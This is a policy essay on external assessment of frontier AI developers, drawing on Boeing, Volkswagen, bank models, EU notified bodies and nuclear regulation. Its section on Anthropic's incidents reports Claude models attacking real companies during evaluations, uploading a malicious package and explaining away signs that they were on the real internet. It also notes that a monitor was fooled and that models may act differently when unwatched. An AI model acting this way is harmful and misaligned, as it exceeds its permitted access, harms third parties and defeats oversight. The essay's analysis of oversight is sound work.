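The Boeing case also gives the asymmetry argument some support. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing probably had too few specialists on the project, and some of its engineers had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects. They could not independently judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS were adequate, which is the shallow oversight that the argument predicts. But by deferring to Boeing, the FAA had let this lack of expertise persist. The reviewers wanted the FAA to hire enough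 experienced engineers that a staff shortage would never determine which checks it delegated. They thought delegation was safe if the regulator stayed properly involved.

The House committee's Democratic staff were harsher. They blamed Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight", which they attributed to regulatory capture, the drift of a regulator towards the interests of the firm it oversees. Their report came from one party, so readers may want to treat its tone with caution, but its central complaint about disclosure agrees with the international review.

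The review team was itself an outside assessor, with 28 members and a chairman. It met for four weeks in total, spent two of them on Boeing's records, and raised a long list of concerns. One was that the manual trim wheel in a Boeing engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in the aircraft. The team already knew which system had failed, so its job was much easier than it would have been for a reviewer before the crashes. It said it had no maintenance experts and declined to judge whether mechanics' training was adequate. Other outsiders who know less than the firm could reasonably do the same with questions they lack the expertise to judge.

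### Volkswagen's diesels

Some Boeing engineers were wrong about MCAS, but the people responsible at Volkswagen knew exactly what was wrong with the company's diesel cars, because they had designed it. The software detected official laboratory tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. On the road the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. In the terms of the model, the company found the whole problem and did not report any of it.

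A small team at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, had commissioned it to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving, on a budget that was tiny by car industry standards. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on American roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the team's laboratory tests.

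The researchers had no access to Volkswagen's software and did not accuse the company of cheating. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency investigated the discrepancy, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to correct them. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat.

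So an outsider with a fraction of the firm's knowledge found the problem by testing under conditions that the firm hadn't prepared for. Unlike AI assessors, the team had a legal limit on nitrogen oxides to test against and a meter that could measure them. Even so, the discovery came about five years after the first of these cars reached American roads, and it took regulators with the power to block sales to get an explanation.

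Volkswagen employees made their cars behave differently under test and could have told a regulator how. An AI model might learn to do this in training without anyone at the developer intending it, and then the developer would not know to report it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

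### Banks' own risk models

Banking regulators also deferred to the firms' knowledge. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mainly its shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. The riskier the loans, the more capital it needs. International rules agreed in 2004 let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, with their supervisor's approval. Banks knew their borrowers better than any official did, but a lower estimate of risk also let them operate with less capital, which usually raises the return to shareholders.

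In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on international banking rules, compared the risk models of 32 large banks by asking the banks to rate the same borrowers. It then calculated how far each bank's model alone would move its capital ratio from a benchmark of 10%. Most banks stayed within one percentage point of the benchmark, but the outliers moved by as much as two points in either direction.

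A bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments after it has scaled them for risk) has a capital ratio of 10%. If a more optimistic model put the same loans and investments at $83 billion, the ratio would be 12%, and if a more pessimistic one put them at $125 billion, it would be 8%. A companion study of trading portfolios found even wider gaps, with the highest capital figure for a single portfolio more than twice the lowest.

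The Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in banks' risk weights for lending to real differences in what they held, and it did not conclude that the banks had cheated. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, especially when the borrowers were governments, other banks or large companies, which seldom default. However well a bank knows such a borrower, it has few past defaults to learn from, so its modellers have to use judgement, which leaves more room for self-interest.

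Developers are in a similar position when they estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, because none of them has a record of catastrophes to learn from. Each bank could see only its own model, so none could have discovered the spread alone. The Committee found it by giving every bank the same problem. It let banks keep using internal models but restricted them in 2017, partly by requiring a bank's total to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. Some supervisors went further and built their own models.

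### The incidents Anthropic hadn't noticed

Aircraft, cars and bank loans are all much better understood than frontier AI, so the most direct test of the argument comes from an AI developer. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an incident METR later investigated. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April.

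In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and extracted passwords and other credentials. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

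Anthropic reported the incidents quickly once it had found them. It halted its cyber evaluations on the day it started looking, told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. But it failed to find the incidents sooner. The company had the transcripts, the models and the staff, yet for about three months nobody there read the relevant records with the right question in mind, until an event at another company prompted them to.

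The incidents also show that a developer and an outside organisation can share a blind spot. Irregular had worked closely with these exercises, but it too was unaware of the open connection. The two victims that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Irregular's role was to build tests for Anthropic, not to judge its safety practices, so this wasn't strictly a failure of independent assessment. Still, a second organisation adds little to an assessment if it starts from the same false belief.

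An independent assessor might well have missed the incidents too. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one. To do better, the assessor would have needed access to all the transcripts, software to search them, and a reason to look for signs of the open internet.

A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts that staff later found while gathering material for METR's planned investigation. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore helped uncover an incident that the company's own search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

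Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and had been cautiously encouraged that its newest model stopped. In the later assessment, it says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their written reasoning. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When its researchers re-ran the newest model from points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped only by luck.

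Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering account of its own models than its first. On this occasion, at least, it did not act like the illustrative developer that hides half of what it finds. But the first account came from people with more information than anyone else had, and within weeks the same people judged it partly wrong. They say they had been in a hurry to disclose.

### Both sides are using weak tools

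Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that its models could misbehave this badly. The company had never tested them on an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic calls the field "unsettled science" and regards building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem. One of its new monitoring tools, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning after the event, would still have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

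Outsiders are no more confident than developers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply much beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that results vary more as systems grow to include several agents. Neither thinks testing is useless, and Mallen said there was now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

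Outsiders also make operational mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

A lack of time further weakens outside evaluators' position. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. Under the evaluation standard AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The short testing period probably made SecureBio much less likely to find problems, regardless of how likely it was to report them.

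When assessment methods are weak, everyone should be less confident in a finding of no problems, whether or not the assessor works for the developer. Weak methods especially undermine the inference that knowing more makes an assessment more reliable. A developer knows a great deal about how it built a model, but if that knowledge doesn't let it predict what the model will do, its advantage over outsiders matters less than the asymmetry argument assumes. Weak evidence also leaves more to judgement, as with the banks' rarely defaulting borrowers, and the developer is the one with a financial stake in the result.

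### What self-assessment does better

The most obvious advantage of self-assessment is speed, which an outsider would struggle to match. Anthropic started its review on a Thursday and had identified three incidents by Friday. An outsider would first have needed a contract, accounts and an explanation of the logs, and METR's later agreement to investigate runs for an initial eight weeks. When a model may be attacking other people's computers, the company has to act long before an outsider can report.

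Insiders also have context that often lets them tell whether an odd result comes from the AI model or from a broken test, so they are less likely to raise a false alarm. The find-and-report model leaves out false alarms, so it overstates the value of outside assessment. Each false alarm takes up staff time and makes people slower to believe the next warning.

Developers' continuous contact with their systems may be their most important advantage. They change their models and the surrounding software constantly, so an outsider who tests one version may describe a system that no longer exists. The FAA's understanding of Boeing's MCAS software, for example, did not keep up with the more aggressive version that Boeing eventually put into service. Boeing's staff worked with the design throughout, but they didn't always update their own safety analyses either. Continuous contact gives a company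 the chance to notice a change, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will assess it.

These are good reasons to keep self-assessment and to let the developer act first. They don't count against adding an outsider unless the outsider makes matters worse. There is a serious argument that a superficial assessment can do so by creating false confidence. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this argument about METR's six researchers at Anthropic. He argued that six people can examine only a small part of the company's work and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. In his experience of large security audits, two auditors make real findings in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He still preferred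 having the six there to not having them. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

To test the objection with numbers, again illustrative, suppose that the developer alone reveals 45% of problems, and that customers and officials catch half of the rest through their own checks. About 27% then slip through. Suppose an outside assessor then finds only 40% of problems and reports 90% of those. The developer and the assessor together leave about 35% unrevealed. If customers and officials see the certificate and stop checking, all of those slip through, which is worse than having no assessor. Under these assumptions, an assessor whose certificate makes others stop checking has to find more than about 56% of problems to do any good. If customers and officials keep checking as before, even the weak assessor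 helps, and only about 18% slip through.

A superficial assessment does harm when people rely on it more than its depth deserves, which is a reason to require assessors to state what they examined and for how long. METR called its October review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight" and said it rested solely on Anthropic's internal report. SecureBio disclosed that its assessment lasted four days. Busy ministers and customers may never read such caveats, so disclosure only partly answers the objection.

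A developer's assessment of its own system can mislead the public. The FAA certified the 737 MAX largely on the basis of Boeing's findings, and passengers could not know how little of the work the agency had checked itself. If governments accepted AI developers' self-assessments as approval, the public could misplace its trust in the same way, without any outside examination to support it.

The danger is greatest when a rule or promise calls for an independent assessment without specifying how deep it must go. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must include. A company could therefore keep its pledge with four days of testing and a short favourable summary.

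## What happens when the law requires assessors before enough of them exist?

In the 1990s, the European Union required outside assessment of medical devices before there were enough good assessors. According to the *not yet* form of the asymmetry argument, such a requirement will produce weak certificates, and for about twenty years it did. Stricter rules later improved the assessors a great deal, but also caused a shortage that the EU is still dealing with.

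### How notified bodies work

Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to agree on detailed technical rules for each kind of product, which could take years. In 1985 they adopted the "New Approach", under which laws set only the goals, such as that a device must not endanger patients, and European standards organisations work out the technical detail. A manufacturer whose product meets the goals puts the CE mark on it and can sell it in every member state.

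A manufacturer can declare for itself that a low-risk product meets EU law. Riskier products need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates to check products against that law before sale. The medical devices that need a certificate range from tracheal tubes to heart valves. No regulator has to approve these devices before sale, according to a European Commission proposal (2012), so the notified body is the main outside check.

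Most notified bodies are private companies. A manufacturer chooses one from any member state and pays its fees. Under the EU's *Council Directive 93/42/EEC* (1993), each government designated its own bodies and reported them to the Commission, which numbered them and published a list.

The system soon produced plenty of assessors. Around 80 bodies handled medical devices between 2000 and 2010, according to Clinica's *More Notified Bodies Bite The Dust*. Their quality varied. Each government decided for itself whether a body was competent, using legal criteria that the Commission later admitted were "very general". A certificate from the most lenient body was as valid as one from the strictest, so a manufacturer with a doubtful product had a reason to look for a lenient body. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with faults like those of a recalled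 product, and found bodies willing to approve it.

### The breast implants that nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its silicone breast implants with medical-grade gel. For years it filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone instead. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 40,000 in the UK and 30,000 in France, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014).

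The fraud lasted until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, always announced its visits. It went to the factory eight times in about ten years, and the company had time to prepare for each visit. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. In 2013 a court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

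French doctors exposed the problem by reporting that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. The French medicines and devices regulator noticed the trend and recalled the implants in March 2010. Doctors had reported only some of the ruptures, and the Commission thought better reporting would have revealed the fraud sooner. The medical harm was less clear than the fraud. In 2014, the EU's scientific committee on health risks found no convincing evidence to justify removing intact PIP implants.

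TÜV Rheinland could have caught this without knowing more about implants than PIP did. It could have bought an implant and had a laboratory analyse the gel, or compared PIP's gel invoices with its output. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of gel, so if its invoices show only 15 tonnes of the approved kind, the rest came from somewhere else. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make this comparison.

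The law already allowed notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, but in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the rules that had applied to PIP, they had no general duty to do so, or to test devices or examine business records. They had to act only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. A body that depends on the manufacturer for its fees and does only what the law requires is unlikely to look for such evidence.

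The case illustrates the worry that weak assessments create false confidence well, but the asymmetry argument's expertise premise poorly. Breast implants had been in the EU's highest risk class since 2003, and surgeons and patients could reasonably take the CE mark to mean that somebody had checked what was inside the implants.

### Inspecting the inspectors

In February 2012 the Commission and member states agreed on a plan to tighten controls without waiting for new legislation. Governments first re-examined the bodies they had designated. By the end of the year, at least eight countries had ordered corrections or narrowed what a body could certify.

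Letting outsiders inspect the notified bodies was more revealing. From early 2013, teams from the Commission and several member states did so together with the national authority responsible for each body. The scheme was voluntary, but it had reached 22 of the 23 countries with notified bodies by May 2014, and the teams had carried out 25 joint assessments by the end of that year, according to the European Commission's *PIP Action Plan*.

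Every inspection found shortcomings, between 5 and 20 each time. In about half the countries, at least one of these was major. The most common problems were:

- missing evidence that staff had the right qualifications
- superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evidence
- poor sampling of the technical files for medium-risk devices

Only 5 of the first 22 bodies inspected had ever made an unannounced visit to a manufacturer. Another 14 had written the right to make one into their contracts or certificates but had never used it. These inspections began almost three years after the PIP recall, by which time the whole industry knew how the fraud had gone undetected.

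Bodies had to correct the faults to keep their designation, and some lost part of their work for a time or had to review every certificate they had issued. One lost its designation, and several others closed during 2013 before anyone had announced an inspection. The teams also found weaknesses in the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the bodies. A government that accredits AI assessors therefore also needs competent staff of its own.

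The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) then made joint assessments compulsory before any new designation or renewal, and spelled out the knowledge and experience a body's staff needed. A separate recommendation asked bodies to make random unannounced visits and to rotate their auditors. In April 2014, 41 of 42 bodies at an industry meeting said their national authorities had asked them to take account of the recommendation, and most had begun at least trial visits. They had done so in less than a year, so inexperience can't have been the main reason they hadn't made such visits before.

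The Commission later judged the joint assessments useful in harmonising standards across Europe. But the Commission was judging its own programme, and its finding concerns how the bodies work. Whether patients became safer is harder to determine, and none of these figures measures it.

### The shortage that followed

In 2017 the EU adopted two regulations, one for medical devices and one for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. They required stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers, more in-house expertise from notified bodies, and an unannounced audit of each certified manufacturer at least once every five years. Existing bodies also had to apply for new designations.

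Bodies could apply for designation from November 2017. Three years later, 44 of the 49 existing medical-device bodies had applied, but only 18 bodies were designated under the new device rules and 5 under the diagnostics rules, according to *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process* (2020). Some left instead, including Lloyd's Register's LRQA. Medtech Insight's *Just Three UK Medical Device Notified Bodies Left As LRQA Pulls Out* reports that LRQA gave clients 90 days' notice that it was withdrawing from both the old system and the new one.

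| When | Notified bodies | Which rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | About 80 at the peak | Old device directives |
| Later, over 18 months | 67, falling to 58 | Old device directives |
| December 2020 | 49 | Old device directives, not counting Turkey |
| December 2020 | 18 | New device regulation |
| April 2023 | 39 | Either new regulation |
| March 2026 | 53, of which 52 for devices | Either new regulation |

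In a 2025 proposal on the Council of the EU's website, the Commission acknowledged that there were very few assessment bodies when the new medical device rules took effect and that this had created bottlenecks. By October 2022, the bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. These figures come from a long-running survey, whose latest edition is the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

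The EU responded by postponing its deadlines. It had already delayed the start of the device regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023, it feared that hospitals would run short of devices, so it let manufacturers who had applied in time keep using old certificates until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Some devices will therefore stay on sale under the old rules for more than a decade after the EU replaced those rules.

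The backlog shrank. Bodies issued about 88 certificates a month under the device regulation between February 2021 and October 2022, and about 500 a month between October 2023 and October 2025. The number of bodies grew much less, so on average they must have become faster or larger. Only about half of the certificates issued so far were first-time, so the count overstates how many new products the bodies examined.

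By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications and received 18,010 certificates. The applications include withdrawals, refusals and nearly 10,000 requests to change an existing certificate, so the gap doesn't show how many devices are waiting. Waiting times are a better measure. In a survey, 62% of bodies said a new certificate for a manufacturer's quality system usually took 13 to 18 months after the contract, and 41% said it took more than 18 months when the certificate also covered a product.

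Manufacturers caused some of the delay. Only 14 of 52 bodies said that most of the applications they received were complete. A lack of resources accounted for only 30 of the more than 500 reasons bodies gave for refusing applications.

Extending the deadlines let manufacturers wait, which probably also removed part of the demand that had been paying for assessors. Any plan to wait until assessors are ready could have the same effect. Certificates from members of Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, then rose by 45% in 2025. Staff numbers have since fallen because there was less work, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

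### Would AI assessors follow the same path?

The legal duty created the market. Few manufacturers would have paid a notified body if they could have sold their devices without one, and without customers, the bodies would have had no reason to train staff. When the EU raised its standards, 44 of the 49 existing bodies invested in meeting them.

But the duty by itself did little for quality. Between the medical-device directive of 1993 and the joint inspections that began in 2013, the bodies had customers, income and practice, yet many could not show that their staff had the right qualifications. Their work improved when officials from other countries began to inspect them and could take away their designation. This experience supports combining the duty with supervision of the assessors from the start, and gives little support to the idea that competence will come with time alone.

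The shortage of AI assessors is smaller than Europe's shortage of medical device reviewers and would be easier to fill. Notified bodies have to deal with thousands of manufacturers, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier AI systems. If ten companies each needed ten full-time assessors, that would be 100 people, about three times METR's staff.

The 100 people would be harder to find than it might seem, because developers often hire away those with the right mix of technical and governance skills, Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher in the headline, thinks mixed teams can get round this shortage by combining people from an established audit firm with cybersecurity testers, staff from AI safety non-profits and perhaps an academic. This seems sensible for company-wide audits, which involve a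 lot of ordinary checking of records and controls. It helps less with elicitation, where a team needs several people with the same rare skill.

Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes audits and researches standards for them but does not carry them out. He expects demand to come partly from insurers, investors and business customers, who could insist on audits without a law. This demand could come sooner than legislation. But a customer wants to know whether the product works and an insurer wants to avoid claims, so neither would necessarily pay for an audit of dangers that fall mainly on other people.

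### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also uses notified bodies, but Article 43 lets companies assess themselves for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, hiring and education. Kahn's article incorrectly describes the Act as requiring an external assessment for high-risk uses such as approving loans.

Notified bodies matter mainly in two areas. AI inside products that already needed one, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing process with AI requirements added. A company can assess its own biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if it follows official European standards in full. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The Act therefore requires an outside assessor where standards are missing, much as IEC 61508 requires more independent assessment for unfamiliar designs.

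The provisions on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives prospective notified bodies more time to qualify, but it also gives most of their potential customers less reason to hire them soon.

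The Commission's AI Office, not a notified body, directly supervises general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require outside evaluation. That requirement appears only in the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show they are complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

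### The Code's exception for a failed search

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explicitly addresses the shortage of assessors. With two exceptions, it commits signatories to ensuring that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests.

One exception covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company has to compare it with a reference model that either went through the full risk process or was on the market before the Code. The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must raise no new risk scenarios. This exception has no end date, but it depends on the level of risk, not on how much outsiders know. A model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors would not qualify.

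The other exception applies when signatories "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days, and signatories must also promptly notify the evaluators they identify. If the search fails, signatories must take the "additional uncertainty" into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

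This rule applies the *not yet* version of the asymmetry argument and improves on it, because the company has to test the claim that nobody is available for each model. That claim should become harder to make as the number of evaluators grows. The company also has to justify its use of either exception in the report it sends to the AI Office.

The exception has no expiry, however. A company can use it for every new model and decides for itself who is "adequately qualified". No public authority designates evaluators under the Code, so there is less control over who does the work than there was over notified bodies in the 1990s. A company could also make its own search for evaluators fail by offering too little time or insisting on control over publication. The AI Office could prevent much of this by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and asking each one why it did not take the job.

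The bar for qualification is not especially high, so searches for evaluators should rarely fail. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience running evaluations, proper information security and an agreement to protect confidential material. The Code's indicative qualifications for testing teams in general include a PhD relevant to the risk, three years' work in the field, or equivalent experience where the field is new. A strict reading of the independence requirement could exclude more people than a lack of skill does, because an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably fail that test.

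The Code also addresses the other two premises of the asymmetry argument. Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate compute, engineering support and information, including past test results and relevant training data where appropriate. Access can include activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without their permission, which addresses the worry that a developer could learn the questions. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than METR had for Claude Opus 5.5 or SecureBio had for Astra.

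The drafters seem to have become more cautious. The first draft promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Appendix 3.5 does not mention the Office as a tester. It tells only smaller companies that they may ask the Office for support.

### American rules

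American lawmakers have instead mostly dealt with the shortage by setting a later date, trying to organise the supply of auditors, or leaving the matter to companies.

| Measure | Status | What it asks of outsiders | How it treats scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | A yearly audit of compliance | Audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Bill that did not pass in 2025 | Auditors must enrol with the state | Would make auditors easier to find and complain about |
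| California SB 813 | Bill that did not pass in 2025 | Optional certification | Would reward companies that use certifiers |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge of September 2026 | Work with an auditor or evaluator | No provision, as nothing is enforceable |

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it. The frontier AI laws that California and New York adopted do not require audits (Cooley, 2026), so Illinois became the first state to require them. Its law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

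A fixed start date is the clearest form of temporary exception, because the exception ends on that date whether or not the companies think auditors are ready. Illinois gave would-be auditors about 18 months after the law was signed. Europe's experience suggests this may be tight, but the work is easier than certifying a novel device. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and whether its internal controls are adequate to meet them, and does not have to work out what a model can do. A firm that already audits companies' controls could learn much of this work.

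The law's narrow scope is also its weakness. SB 315 requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess them, but the developer decides how extensive that use is. If a framework promises outside testing "as appropriate", an auditor can confirm that the company followed its framework even if outsiders tested very little. Illinois therefore treats the asymmetry argument as grounds for only a temporary exception from compliance audits, but lets developers decide indefinitely how much outsiders test the models themselves.

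Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company the law covers, so a company would obey mostly to protect its reputation. The act also sets rules on auditors' access and on the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These rules may matter more than the fine, because a developer that refused access would be refusing an auditor whose results fall under the publication rules.

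The 2025 text of AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors. Anyone auditing an AI system under a California statute would first have to enrol with a state agency, and the public could report auditors for misconduct. The bill wouldn't require developers to hire auditors, and enrolling would not test an auditor's competence. The register would resemble the EU's published list of notified bodies, but without the official designation those bodies need. It would still give regulators a count of available auditors, which anyone arguing that it is too early to require audits should want to know.

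SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, relied on incentives. The attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would gain some protection in court if someone sued it over harm from its model. A company could instead assess itself indefinitely without that protection, so in that sense the exception would be permanent.

SB 813 has much in common with Europe's early system of notified bodies, since private certifiers would have depended on the companies that chose them. Weak certificates misled patients in Europe, and SB 813 carried the further risk that they would make it harder for victims to win compensation. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's licence, but European authorities had the same power over notified bodies and seldom used it until somebody inspected those bodies.

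The White House accord does not define a qualified auditor or set a deadline for companies to have one. A company that couldn't find an auditor, or didn't look for one, would not break any law.

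## How did nuclear, banking and medicines regulators build their competence?

Someone who accepts that few outsiders can assess frontier AI today could still argue that regulators have caught up with better-informed firms before, in nuclear power, banking and medicines. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Reserve and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all learned to check firms' technical evidence with their own analyses. This took each of them years, and each still had serious failures.

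### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulators initially knew at least as much as the industry. Until 1954 the law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a near-monopoly on the technology. Congress then opened it to private companies, and told the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Regulators fell behind in the 1960s, when manufacturers began selling reactors several times larger than any in operation, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so the caseload per person rose nearly fivefold.

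Nuclear power was too new for general standards, so the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged each plant separately, and a panel of part-time outside experts reviewed the applications. In 1966 this panel pressed the AEC to study what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water and melted. The main protection was an emergency system that would flood the core with water, and engineers had little experimental evidence that it would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested the idea on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water never reached the core because it ran out through the break that had caused the leak.

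The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test didn't prove that the real systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents. The AEC tried to keep the news from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and it wanted support for a new type of reactor, to which it had already diverted money from safety research. Its own researchers had found the problem, but its job of promoting nuclear power gave it a reason to keep quiet.

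In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The act set up a research office in the NRC. It also required other federal agencies to do research for the NRC at the NRC's expense, and to give it information and access to their facilities to help it acquire expertise. The NRC could therefore draw on the national laboratories, which already had the scientists and test equipment.

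The NRC uses this research for confirmatory analysis, in which it checks a company's safety calculations with its own calculations or experiments. A reviewer might enter the design figures from the company's application into a computer code that the NRC trusts and compare the results with the company's. The NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a guide for staff who review new reactors, tells them to check only a sample of the company's analyses. Good reasons for a check include a novel design feature, an unusual method, or a need to confirm how equipment would respond to an accident. A manager should approve the work and has to consider why the staff can't rely on the application.

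Reviewers can't base a decision on their own calculation alone. If it differs significantly from the company's, they ask the company to explain the difference and put the answer on the record. They can also call on the NRC's research staff or on contractors when they lack the time or experience. For the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, for example, the NRC worked with Idaho National Laboratory on calculations to check assumptions in the agency's own risk model.

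### Inspectors who stay at the plant

Under the AEC, and in the NRC's first years, inspectors travelled to plants from regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time on site. Much of their work was reading the company's records. A trial from 1974 to 1976 placed inspectors near the plants instead. According to *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980), they spent more time on site and learned more about the plants. The NRC then compared several arrangements, including a 24-hour watch on control rooms. It chose to put at least one full-time inspector at each site, which would more than double on-site time for about 30% more money.

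The NRC had 20 resident inspectors at plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. By September 1979 it had 40, short of its goal of 49. After the accident at Three Mile Island that March, it aimed for 157 by late 1980, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector. Today there are about 150, with at least two at each plant. NRC rules require operators to give them office space and the same access as regular employees. Charnock and colleagues cite this as one precedent for embedded assessment of AI.

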